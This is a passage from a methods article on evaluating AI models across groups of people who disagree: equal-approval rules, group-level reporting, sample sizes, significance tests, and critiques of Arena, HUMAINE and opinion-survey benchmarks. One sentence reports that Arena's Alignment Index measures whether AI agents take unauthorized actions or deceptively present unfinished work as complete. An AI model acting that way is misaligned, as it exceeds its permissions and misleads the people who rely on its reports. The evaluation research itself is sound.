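| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
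| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

On average, the balanced answer scored less than 0.10 lower with each side than an answer that took that side. This is encouraging because it suggests that one answer can serve people who disagree without a large loss to either side. The result doesn't show that GPT is the most neutral model, because only GPT was instructed to write a balanced answer, and without those instructions it leaned further toward the liberal side than any other model.

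Calling these scores "approval" also overstates them. On this scale, 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" that one approves of the answer, and 0.75 means "agree". Even the balanced answer averaged below "agree". *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) says that the rule still applies when no answer wins high approval from both sides. An evaluator should therefore report the level of approval along with the gap.

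Some losses were much larger than the average. On abortion, the conservative side's approval fell by 0.26 when the answer included both views. On moving police funding to social services, the liberal side's approval fell by 0.14. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

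### Who gains from equal approval

Equal approval gives a side with 10% of the population as much influence as one with 90%. Stray and colleagues welcome this as protection for minorities, though their framework also allows approval in proportion to each side's size. The harder problem is that a side can gain by understating its approval. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.65 with both sides, and a slanted one scores 0.70 with side A and 0.50 with side B. The balanced answer wins because the two sides approve of it equally. But if side A's members lower their rating of it to 0.40, the gap between the sides becomes 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the slanted answer, so the slanted answer wins. It would also win under a rule that picks the answer with the highest minimum score. Paid participants had little reason to lower their ratings this way, but organized voters on a public leaderboard would.

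Someone also has to decide what the sides are. Stray and colleagues used one standard survey question per issue, so people could belong to different sides on different issues. This was sensible because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. For issues with more than two views, they suggest that if the evaluator represents k positions, any sufficiently like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population should get one of them.

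Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. Stray and colleagues partly agree. They want enough AI systems to be neutral that people who disagree still share some sources they trust, but they don't want every system to be neutral. They also concede that formal equality between unequal sides can preserve the status quo, but reply that the sides often dispute which of them has more power.

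A separate objection is that people can approve of falsehoods. The study avoided this problem by using questions about values. Stray and colleagues expect arguments that mislead people about one side to lose approval from that side, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Matching the rule to the use

The choice of ranking method depends partly on how the ranking will be used. If users will try several models and keep one, local stability is the natural test. If a company will distribute requests among models, a lottery fits better, and a robust lottery is worth the extra data it needs when the mix of users is likely to change. Maximum equal approval suits a single answer that people on opposing sides will all read.

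| Rule | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Local stability | No excluded model has more than 1/k of users who prefer it to the whole top k. The algorithm proves only a much looser limit but met this one in simulations. | Several comparisons from each user. Mild and strong preferences count the same. Blocs smaller than 1/k have no claim. |
| Maximal lottery | No model or mix beats it on average in the pooled votes. Duplicates don't help. | Often no single winner. A 60% majority can take everything. |
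| Robust lottery | The best possible worst-case win rate when group weights shift within a set limit. Weaker copies don't help. | Many votes per pair in every group. Small, noisy groups can block a favorite. The analyst defines the groups, and the best-served ones lose a little. |
| Maximum equal approval | The most equal approval among answers that no other answer improves on for one side without losing the other. | Ratings and positions on every issue. A side can gain by withholding approval. Approval may be low, and the answer may be false. |

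## Reporting results group by group

Robust lotteries and maximum equal approval both need a separate result for each group. Readers need those results too, because they may disagree with the evaluator about which rule should pick the winner. A distributional report gives the spread of results over groups or individuals as well as the average. An evaluator can produce one in five steps:

1. Choose the groups and publish the choice before seeing any results.
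2. Decide how precise each group's result must be, and recruit enough judges in each group.
3. Compute each group's result with an interval around it.
4. Report the spread across groups and, where the data allow it, across the people inside them.
5. State the weights behind any average.

The order matters most for the choice of groups, because given enough ways to divide the voters, a laboratory can usually find one that makes its model look good, and a critic can usually find one that makes it look bad.

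### How much demographics explain

Evaluators mostly group people by age, gender and ethnicity, which are easy to ask about and appear in the census. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether such groups judge chatbots differently. They hired 123 Americans to rate the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and kept 104 after removing careless raters. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Every rater judged every conversation, so all the groups saw the same topics.

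In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A gap like this is unsurprising given the history of racist violence in the United States. Its size is uncertain, at 34 points plus or minus 27, because there were so few raters, and the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration. Raters also disagreed within each group, as about seven Black raters did not call it unsafe and nine White raters did.

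Over whole datasets, demographics explain little of the disagreement between individuals. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in ratings of the same text a single demographic trait explains. The highest figure was 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in the POPQUORN dataset and 6.2% in D3CODE, which has raters in 21 countries. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

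Even in combination, demographic traits explain little of the variation between raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined eight safety datasets and found that age, gender and (where available) ethnicity together reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 5.25% on average. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined ratings of sexism in tweets and found that differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained error combined. The 8% is not comparable with the other percentages because its total includes differences between texts.

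It would be a mistake to conclude that groups don't matter. In the 80/20 example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the new model, so the two majorities want opposite things. The share of the variance in votes that group membership explains is the variance between the groups divided by the total:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.6 - 0.3)^2}{0.54 \times 0.46} = 0.058.$$

A trait that explains under 6% of the variance can therefore separate a group that prefers the new model from one that clearly rejects it. Wang and colleagues explain why such differences are easy to miss. Averaging over $n$ people divides the variance from differences between individuals by $n$ but leaves any difference between the groups unchanged. In their experiments, telling a language model a rater's demographics gave little consistent help in predicting that person's rating but improved estimates of average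 ratings.

### Do group labels stereotype people?

The same figures support an objection to group reporting. If readers can infer so little about a person from a label, a table of results by ethnicity may lead them to expect a difference that most individuals won't show. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to representing a group by a single view because that treats its members as all alike. Saakyan and colleagues warn that people could use such data to generalize about individuals.

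This is a good argument against using a label to decide what a particular user wants. Someone who assumes that a member of group A prefers the new model will be wrong 40% of the time, and two random members of A agree with each other only 52% of the time. It is a weaker argument against measuring the groups. Without the labels, the evaluator would have only the overall 54% and would not know that most of group B prefers the old model.

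An evaluator can reduce the harm by writing "60% of group A preferred the new model" instead of "Group A prefers the new model," which is wrong about the 320 members who did not. The evaluator should also keep the prompts on which groups agree, because a report containing only divisive prompts exaggerates how much the groups differ.

How much a group appears to agree also depends on the measure. In DICES, Latine raters agreed most by a standard reliability index, but White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Publishing the full split of votes in each group avoids having to choose between such measures.

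### Groups based on values

If people disagree because of their values, an evaluator could group them by values. *ExpertIVS* (2026) gave a language model descriptions of individuals' values and had it answer the World Values Survey as those people. Removing their demographic details lowered its average accuracy across 12 countries only from 90.78% to 90.54%. The test favors values because the survey is about values, but the result suggests that demographics often stand in for values, which an evaluator could ask about directly.

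The value questions must not be too close to the outcome. If an evaluator asks people whether they like short answers and then reports that the model with shorter answers wins among those who do, the result is nearly true by definition. Value groups also take longer to measure, and the census doesn't measure their size, so the weights for a pooled average must come from another source.

As an easier substitute, Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters by country into four quadrants, using the survey's traditional–secular and survival–self-expression scales. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe according to raters in exactly one quadrant. One was a comment asking how many decades the Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

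The 10% is a rough estimate. A quadrant needed only three votes on an item to count, and the share drops to about 3% when the researchers require a probability above 70% instead of 50%. Country is also a crude guide to a person's values. The finding is still useful because a panel from one quadrant would have missed these items no matter how many people it included.

### Groups inferred from votes

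An evaluator can also let a program sort people by how they voted. This can find a bloc that no survey question identifies, but it can also create groups that reflect no real difference between people. Suppose 1,000 people each judge ten pairs of answers by flipping a coin for each pair. If the evaluator puts the half with the most votes for the new model in one group and the rest in another, the new model wins about 62% of the time in the first group and 38% in the second. This looks like a group reversal, even though nobody has a preference.

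The solution is to form the groups using some of each person's votes and compute the results from the rest. In the coin-flipping example, both groups would return to about 50%. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking whether the groups reappear when the data are resampled and whether they predict answers to new questions better than simple descriptors do. A group that passes these checks may still have no clear meaning, so an evaluator who wants to call it "cautious users" should ask its members whether that description fits.

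### Intersections and privacy

Results reported separately by gender and by ethnicity can miss a pattern that affects women of one ethnicity. Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with ratings of 990 other conversations, which gave them 252 raters in total from the United States and India. They found strong combined effects of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, two groups that the single label "Asian" would have merged.

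Splitting a panel by several traits at once can leave very few people in each group. Two genders, three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political parties make 72 cells, so a panel of 1,000 has an average of about 14 people in each. A result near 50% in a cell that size has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. The evaluator should choose a few combinations they have some reason to expect will matter, and recruit extra people for them.

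Weights for combinations of groups also require joint population figures. If 20% of a city's residents are over 65 and 10% were born abroad, multiplying the two gives 2% for people who are both, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Wu, Chen and colleagues multiply such figures because many countries publish nothing better, and acknowledge that the result is approximate.

Small cells create a privacy problem too. If a table shows that all four members of a cell chose the old model, anyone who knows that a particular person was in that cell knows how that person voted. Leaving the cell blank doesn't help if a reader can subtract the other cells from the total. Merging small cells helps, but the evaluator should set the merging rule before the vote, since merging afterward could hide a bad result.

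### How many judges each group needs

For a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent votes, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the evaluator repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate. For the 1,000 votes in the example, the formula gives:

| Group | Votes | Win rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 60% | ± 3.4 points |
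| B | 200 | 30% | ± 6.4 points |
| B, if only 20 members vote | 20 | 30% | ± 20 points |

The formula is unreliable with only 20 votes. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 15% to 52%, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that half of group B prefers the new model.

The precision of a group's result depends on how many of its members vote, and hardly at all on the group's share of the population. For a result near 50%, about 96 votes give an interval of ± 10 points and about 384 give ± 5. If the laboratory recruits 500 people from each group instead of 800 from the majority and 200 from B, the estimate of the minority's view improves considerably, with B's interval narrowing from ± 6.4 to ± 4.0 points. The interval for the pooled average, with weights restored to 80/20, widens only from ± 3.0 to ± 3.5.

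These intervals assume that every vote comes from a different person. If each person votes $m$ times and two votes by the same person have correlation $\rho$, the intervals grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With ten votes per person and a correlation of 0.2, B's 200 votes come from 20 people and its interval is ± 10.6 points.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show how much it can matter whether a significance test allows for the same people having rated many items. They compared a simulated model that matched human ratings with a copy whose ratings they had partly scrambled, and computed the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. With 5,000 DICES ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored the repeated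 raters and 0.045 when they allowed for them. On social media comments that people had rated in batches, allowing for repeated raters raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures they tried.

### Testing many groups

A difference is conventionally significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If an evaluator runs 22 independent tests and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is

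$$1 - 0.95^{22} \approx 0.68.$$

HUMAINE has 22 groups, which overlap because each person has an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation. The overlap would change the exact figure, but the danger is the same. A laboratory that tests all 22 groups should publish every result, because readers who see only one can't tell whether it arose by chance.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 22, so each p-value must be below 0.0023. Saakyan and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/22, the second with twice that, and so on. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that difference and all those before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted differences to 5% or less.

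Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the other 18 are above 0.05. Without a correction, the evaluator would report four differences. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three and Bonferroni keeps one.

Small groups create the opposite danger, that a real preference goes undetected. If only 20 members of group B vote and the new model's true win rate among them is 30%, an exact test against 50% will miss their preference for the old model about 58% of the time. A laboratory that reports no significant differences between groups may therefore simply have recruited too few people to detect any.

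### Partial pooling

An evaluator with many small groups can borrow information from the larger ones. Partial pooling moves each group's result toward the overall average, and moves it further when the group has fewer votes. If $x_g$ is the group's observed result, $\mu$ the overall average, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the groups' true results and $s_g$ the standard error of $x_g$, then a simple version is

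$$\hat{x}_g = \lambda_g x_g + (1-\lambda_g)\mu, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}.$$

Suppose group B is one of many groups whose true win rates average 54% with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 200 votes, $\lambda_g$ is 0.90 and B's result moves only from 30% to 32%. With 20 votes, $\lambda_g$ is 0.49, B's result moves from 30% to 42%, and its interval shrinks from ±20 to ±14 points.

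If the assumptions hold, such estimates are closer to the truth on average than the raw results. Homan and colleagues used a model of this kind partly because their groups were so uneven in size, with only ten Indigenous raters, and HUMAINE pools its groups in a similar way. But the method assumes that a small group resembles the rest until enough of its members have voted to show otherwise. This is a serious drawback when evaluating pluralism, because the evaluator hopes to detect unusual minorities. In the example with 20 votes, pooling halved B's distance from the average. The report should give the raw result and the vote count beside the pooled result, and state which groups the evaluator pooled.

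### More raters or more prompts

With money for 1,000 votes, an evaluator could collect one vote on each of 1,000 prompts or 20 votes on each of 50. With $N$ prompts and $K$ different raters for each, the variance of the average win rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{NK}.$$

The budget fixes $NK$, so only using more prompts can reduce the variance further. If the new model's win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval around 54% is ± 3.1 points with 1,000 prompts and ± 6.2 with 50. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that rankings were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents.

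One vote per prompt can't show whether people are divided. If a group is evenly split, three raters will all agree 25% of the time, five will 6% of the time, and ten will 0.2% of the time. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used five sets of human ratings to simulate the choice between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. On every set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell a good model from a degraded one on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

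These studies disagree partly about what to measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise using more items to check a model against the majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion. A distributional report needs both, so the evaluator can collect single votes on many prompts to estimate win rates and repeated votes on a smaller set to measure disagreement. Ten raters from each of two groups on 50 prompts would require another 1,000 votes. With 22 groups that don't overlap, this would rise to 11,000, which is a good reason to keep the list of groups short.

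### Ways to summarize the spread

A table with every group's result, vote count and interval is the best starting point, because readers can weight the groups as they choose. A table with many groups is hard to read, so evaluators usually add a summary.

The worst-group result is the simplest summary, but noise biases it downward. If 22 groups all have a true win rate of 50%, the lowest observed result will average about 47% with 1,000 votes per group, 40% with 100 and 29% with 20. An evaluator could therefore find a "worst group" at 30%, just like group B, even when every group has the same true win rate. A laboratory could also raise its worst-group result by testing fewer groups.

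In the 80/20 example, the bias is negligible because there are only two groups, 30 points apart. When the groups are closer together, the evaluator can use half the votes to identify the lowest group and the other half to measure its result.

Another summary is the share of people who would be worse off with the new model. Assuming each person is worse off with the model they like less, that share is 46% of the panel, or 460 people. Of these, 320 belong to group A, so most of the people who lose are in the group that "wins". If we count groups instead, one of the two is worse off, but splitting a group changes that figure. Neither count shows how much anyone loses.

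If each person has given several ratings, quantiles can show that. The evaluator subtracts each person's average rating for the old model from their average for the new one and reports, for example, the 10th percentile, the value below which a tenth of people fall. This requires no group labels, but noise makes people's scores vary more than their preferences do. Suppose everyone truly prefers the new model on 60% of prompts and judges ten of them. About 17% of people will still choose it four times or fewer, so the 10th percentile of personal win rates will be 40% even though everyone's true rate is 60%.

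An inequality-sensitive average puts more weight on low results. The welfare function of Sorensen and colleagues can do this for groups. If group $g$ has share $s_g$ of the population and result $x_g$, then

$$W_\alpha = \left(\sum_g s_g\, x_g^{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

and at $\alpha = 1$ the formula becomes the weighted geometric mean. For the new model's 60% and 30%, it gives:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | No limit |
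|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_\alpha$ | 54% | 52% | 50% | 42% | 30% |

The old model would score 50% against itself in both groups, and so 50% at every $\alpha$. The new model scores higher than this when $\alpha$ is below 2 and lower when $\alpha$ is above 2. Publishing this break-even value is more useful than publishing one score, because readers can decide for themselves how much they care about inequality.

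The formula works better with ratings than with win rates, because win rates make the result depend on the opponent. If both models face the new model instead, the new one scores 50% by definition. The old one wins 40% in group A and 70% in group B, which gives it 44% at $\alpha = 2$, so the new model now leads where the two had tied. The formula also can't use individual votes. If a vote against a model counts as zero, one such vote makes the average zero whenever $\alpha$ is 1 or more.

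### A one-page template

The core of the template below comes from Wu and Bodhwani's minimum reporting standard. The other rows cover the choice of groups, the tests, the pooling and the summaries of the spread. The numbers continue the 80/20 example, and the recruitment and prompt details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Most residents prefer the new model to the old one. This is not a claim about range of views, steering or matching opinion shares. |
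| Reference population | Adult residents of one city: 80% in group A, 20% in group B |
| Panel | 1,000 residents at randomly drawn addresses, 800 from A and 200 from B; 35% of those invited took part |
| Groups | A and B, from a question asked before voting. The evaluator published this choice in advance and tested no other groups. |
| Prompts and answers | A different real request for each person; one answer from each model at default settings, in random order |
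| Judgment and metric | One vote per person on which answer is better, with no option to tie; win rate of the new model; no language-model judges |
| Result for group A | 480 of 800 votes: 60% ± 3.4 points |
| Result for group B | 60 of 200 votes: 30% ± 6.4 points |
| Gap between groups | 30 ± 7.2 points |
| Pooled average | 54% ± 3.0 points, with weights of 80% and 20% |
| Equal-group average | 45% ± 3.6 points, with weights of 50% each |
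| Worst-group result | 30%, in group B, the lower of two groups |
| People who prefer the old model | 460: 320 in A and 140 in B |
| Inequality-sensitive average | Level with the old model at $\alpha = 2$, behind it above that, with the old model as opponent |
| Tests | Three: each group against 50%, and the gap. All p-values are below 0.001, so all three survive a Bonferroni correction. |
| Partial pooling | None |
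| Privacy | The smallest published count is 60 people. |
| Not measured | Strength of preference, differences inside A and B by age or other traits, and disagreement on individual prompts |

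## How existing benchmarks choose and report their judges

Few public benchmarks provide enough information to fill in every row of that template. Benchmarks differ in who judged the models, how the organizers recruited those judges, how many came from each group, how the organizers combined their verdicts, and what they published about each group.

### Arena's voters and scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has by far the most votes. In February 2026 Arena reported more than 5 million, up from over 3 million in May 2025. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can vote as often as they like, and the voters include AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count toward the ranking.

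Arena sets no quotas, and people who vote more often have more influence on its ranking. If 1,000 visitors vote once each and 20 enthusiasts vote 100 times each, the enthusiasts make up 2% of the voters but supply two thirds of the votes.

Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model that includes "style control". LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced this adjustment to separate the substance of an answer from its appearance. It takes account of an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. In simplified form,

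$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big),$$

where $x_k$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. Each $\beta_k$ is the same for all voters. If younger visitors like long answers and older ones like short answers, a single weight can't describe both. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers looked alike, which is not the same as which model either age group would choose.

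Arena also publishes rankings for categories of prompts, such as hard ones, but not for groups of voters. Arena Expert, which LMArena used to compare models on "general" and "expert" prompts, also groups prompts rather than voters, so a model that leads on expert prompts may have won the votes of students asking difficult questions. Arena's ranking software includes an example that analyzes voter patterns, but according to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the example uses data from PRISM.

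LMArena reports confidence intervals beside the scores, but they don't allow for any difference between its visitors and the public.

Since July 2026, some Arena rankings have involved no new voters. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models built from millions of earlier votes. Applying past visitors' preferences to new answers in this way can't add the views of people who never visited the site. The Alignment Index that Arena launched in October has little to do with pluralism. It measures whether AI agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or deceptively present work as complete.

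### The dispute over private testing

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions. They objected that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Cohere says the researchers analyzed 2 million comparisons made between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They concluded that some models gained an unfair advantage from private testing and from being selected more often for comparisons, and that developers were learning to do well on Arena instead of making better models.

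Private testing can inflate a score. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each receives 1,000 votes against opponents of the same strength. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of the 27 will be about 22 points too high on average. An evenly matched model would then appear to win 53% of the time.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for testing models before release had been public since March 2024, and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions, and to mark retired models more clearly. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* that LMArena accepted some of the criticisms but disputed some of the numbers.

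Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The programmer Simon Willison noted the paper's disclosure that some of its authors had submitted models to the site and that this experience prompted the study. In the passage he quotes, they say that one of their models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. Arena sells evaluations to companies, including the laboratories it ranks.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026 and still allows companies to test several versions privately. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. If a company tested it anonymously before release, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This is a sensible response to lucky scores. In the example, adding 3,000 fresh votes to the original 1,000 would reduce the average error from 22 points to between five and six, and using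 only the fresh votes would remove it.

A company that uses Arena votes to choose among 27 versions is fitting its product to a self-selected panel. If the chosen version suits Arena's visitors better than it suits other people, fresh votes from similar visitors won't reveal the difference. For a claim about the public, this fitting is a more serious problem than luck. Arena also shares conversation data with the providers of unreleased models to help them improve.

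The policy also says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased regardless of the sampling rates. Reweighting may correct for how often each pair of models is compared, but Arena could not correct for the mix of voters in the same way without knowing who they are.

### HUMAINE's recruited panel

HUMAINE began as a response to these problems. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people through Prolific, paid them £9 an hour and sorted them into 22 overlapping groups, or strata. The United States and the United Kingdom each had three age bands and four ethnic groups. The other eight strata were political groups, three in the United States and five in the United Kingdom.

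Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models, at least three times. They then chose a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and overall. The typical conversation had six turns, and the task took about 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini checked for careless messages. Participants had to leave after three warnings, and fewer than 1.6% did.

The study compared 28 models and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each stratum. Because 28 models form 378 pairs, each stratum has an average of only five to seven comparisons per pair, so separate win rates for every pair in every stratum would be mostly noise. The study also has very little data on each individual. Its 119,890 verdicts come from just under 24,000 comparisons with five verdicts each, or about one comparison per participant, which is too few to test local stability.

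Petrova and colleagues therefore estimated the group results with a hierarchical model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties and uses partial pooling. For a particular rater, model A's advantage over model B is

$$\eta = \theta_A - \theta_B + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\Delta_A - \Delta_B\right), \qquad \Delta_A = u_A^{\text{age}} + u_A^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_A^{\text{politics}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general level, and each $u$ is an adjustment for one of the rater's groups. The three possible verdicts then have probabilities

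$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \quad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu,$$

where a larger $\nu$ means more ties. The researchers estimated a separate $\nu$ for each quality. An advantage of 0.2 gives A a win rate of about 59%, counting ties as half, if evenly matched models tie 10% of the time. If they tie 65% of the time, as judges did on trust, ethics and safety, the same advantage gives A only about 53%.

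The data determine how far the adjustments can spread on each trait, but the statistical model's starting assumption is that group differences are small. Under that assumption, a typical adjustment would move an even contest to about 52% to 48%. Thousands of comparisons can outweigh the assumption, though they may not do so for a preference that appears in only one group. The formula also adds the adjustments together, so it could not represent a case where young Republicans disliked a model that other young people and other Republicans liked, however many young Republicans took part.

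In the overall ranking, each model's score is its expected number of wins if it faced each of the other 27 models once, after census weighting and with ties counted as half a win.

### What HUMAINE found about age, ethnicity and politics

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth, respectively, among those aged 55 and over. Gemini did better with older people, ranking first among them in both countries.

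Older people also declared more ties, both on the overall winner (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group) and on how well the models performed the task (39%, compared with 32%). Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may find it harder to tell which model is more useful, or may expect something different from AI.

The age result is the best evidence so far that a leaderboard with mostly young voters could mislead older users. But ranks exaggerate small gaps. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in score could move a model several places. An account of an earlier release, Prolific's *HUMAINE*, reports that the group differences were not large enough to change the top of the ranking fundamentally. It also found more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political ones, while the paper found the opposite, so only the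 age finding looks stable. Some of the age gap may also reflect differences in what people asked about, because participants chose their own topics.

The paper's results by quality are less consistent. It states that Gemini ranked first on all five measures, but later that a DeepSeek model led on communication style. Either way, xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication. Differences this large show that the ranking depends on which question is asked as well as on who judges.

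Prolific publishes much more about groups than Arena does. It reports rankings for all 22 strata, each model's best and worst group, and a consistency score that rises as a model's results vary less between groups. A model can score high on consistency by doing equally badly with every group.

The study covers only two countries and does not stratify by gender, education or income. All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and benefits commercially if evaluators prefer recruited panels. The company has released the data, which Khalaf and colleagues have already used, so others can check the results. But they can't use the data to find out how people on Prolific differ from people of the same age, ethnicity and politics who would never join such a website.

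Petrova and colleagues call HUMAINE a living benchmark, but in November 2026 Prolific's *Leaderboards* still described a ranking of 27 models, the same number as in the first release. The company had meanwhile added HUMAINE Health, which records how the public uses and judges health advice from AI and has practicing clinicians check the advice. This applies the earlier suggestion to ask patients and doctors different questions.

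### Tests based on opinion surveys

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, both from 2023, use people's survey answers rather than asking anyone to judge a model's output. The researchers give a model multiple-choice questions from existing surveys and compare the probability it assigns to each option with the share of people who chose it. According to Wu and Bodhwani, OpinionQA makes this comparison for the United States as a whole and for 60 demographic groups, and also tests whether a model's answers move closer to a group's when it is told to answer as a member of that group. GlobalOpinionQA makes the comparison by country.

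These tests use the original surveys' samples, which are often much better than a company could afford for its own panel. The results can support a claim that a model matches people's opinions, but not that it serves those people well. For example, someone who opposes gun control might still want a chatbot to explain the case for it.

The result also depends on how researchers obtain the model's answers. They can read the probability of the first word, ask the same question many times, or ask the model to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these as the same measurement.

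Newer tests cover more detailed groups. WorldValuesBench (2024) evaluates groups defined by combinations of traits, such as continent, education and whether someone lives in a city. SubPOP (2025) tests predictions for groups that were missing from the training data. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) tests whether a model preserves the differences between countries, which a country-by-country score can miss.

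Suppose 70% of people in one country and 50% in another agree with a statement. A model that predicts 60% for both countries and a model that predicts 80% and 40% are both off by ten points in each country. Averaging the errors across the two countries gives the models the same score, even though the first erases the difference between the countries and the second doubles it.

The older tests remain in use. Wu and Bodhwani list a method from 2025 whose developers evaluated it on GlobalOpinionQA.

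### OvertonBench and the size of a viewpoint

In OvertonBench, the coverage test described earlier, people rated how well models' replies represented their own views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited the 1,208 participants on Prolific and paid them $13 an hour. Of the 60 questions, 15 came from a study of political slant and 45 from PRISM. The researchers formed the opinion groups without using people's ratings of the models, which avoids the circular results that can arise when an evaluator infers groups from votes.

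The main weakness is that these groups are small. Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people rated the replies to each question. The average score for covering exactly one viewpoint was 0.169, which implies roughly six viewpoints per question and about ten people per viewpoint. On gun control, 5% of participants held the mixed position, so about three people would judge whether a reply covered it. If they rate a reply 5, 4 and 4, the model gets credit for covering their viewpoint. If one of the 4s becomes a 2, the average falls to 3.7 and the model gets no credit.

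The researchers define a viewpoint as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but in practice they require a minimum average rating, which can give a different result. If three people give ratings of 5, 5 and 1, two of them feel fully represented, but the average of 3.7 is too low for the viewpoint to count as covered. The researchers tried other thresholds and found the rankings stable.

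The models often failed to represent even the most common view. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by its share of participants, a reply that covered only the most common one would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues think the ratings in large groups may be noisier, because people with the same opinion don't always agree on whether a reply represents it.

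The ranking also depends on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political-slant questions but worst on the PRISM questions when viewpoints were weighted by size. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked o4-mini first overall in an earlier version with 100 participants and 30 questions, but ranked DeepSeek V3 first in the full study.

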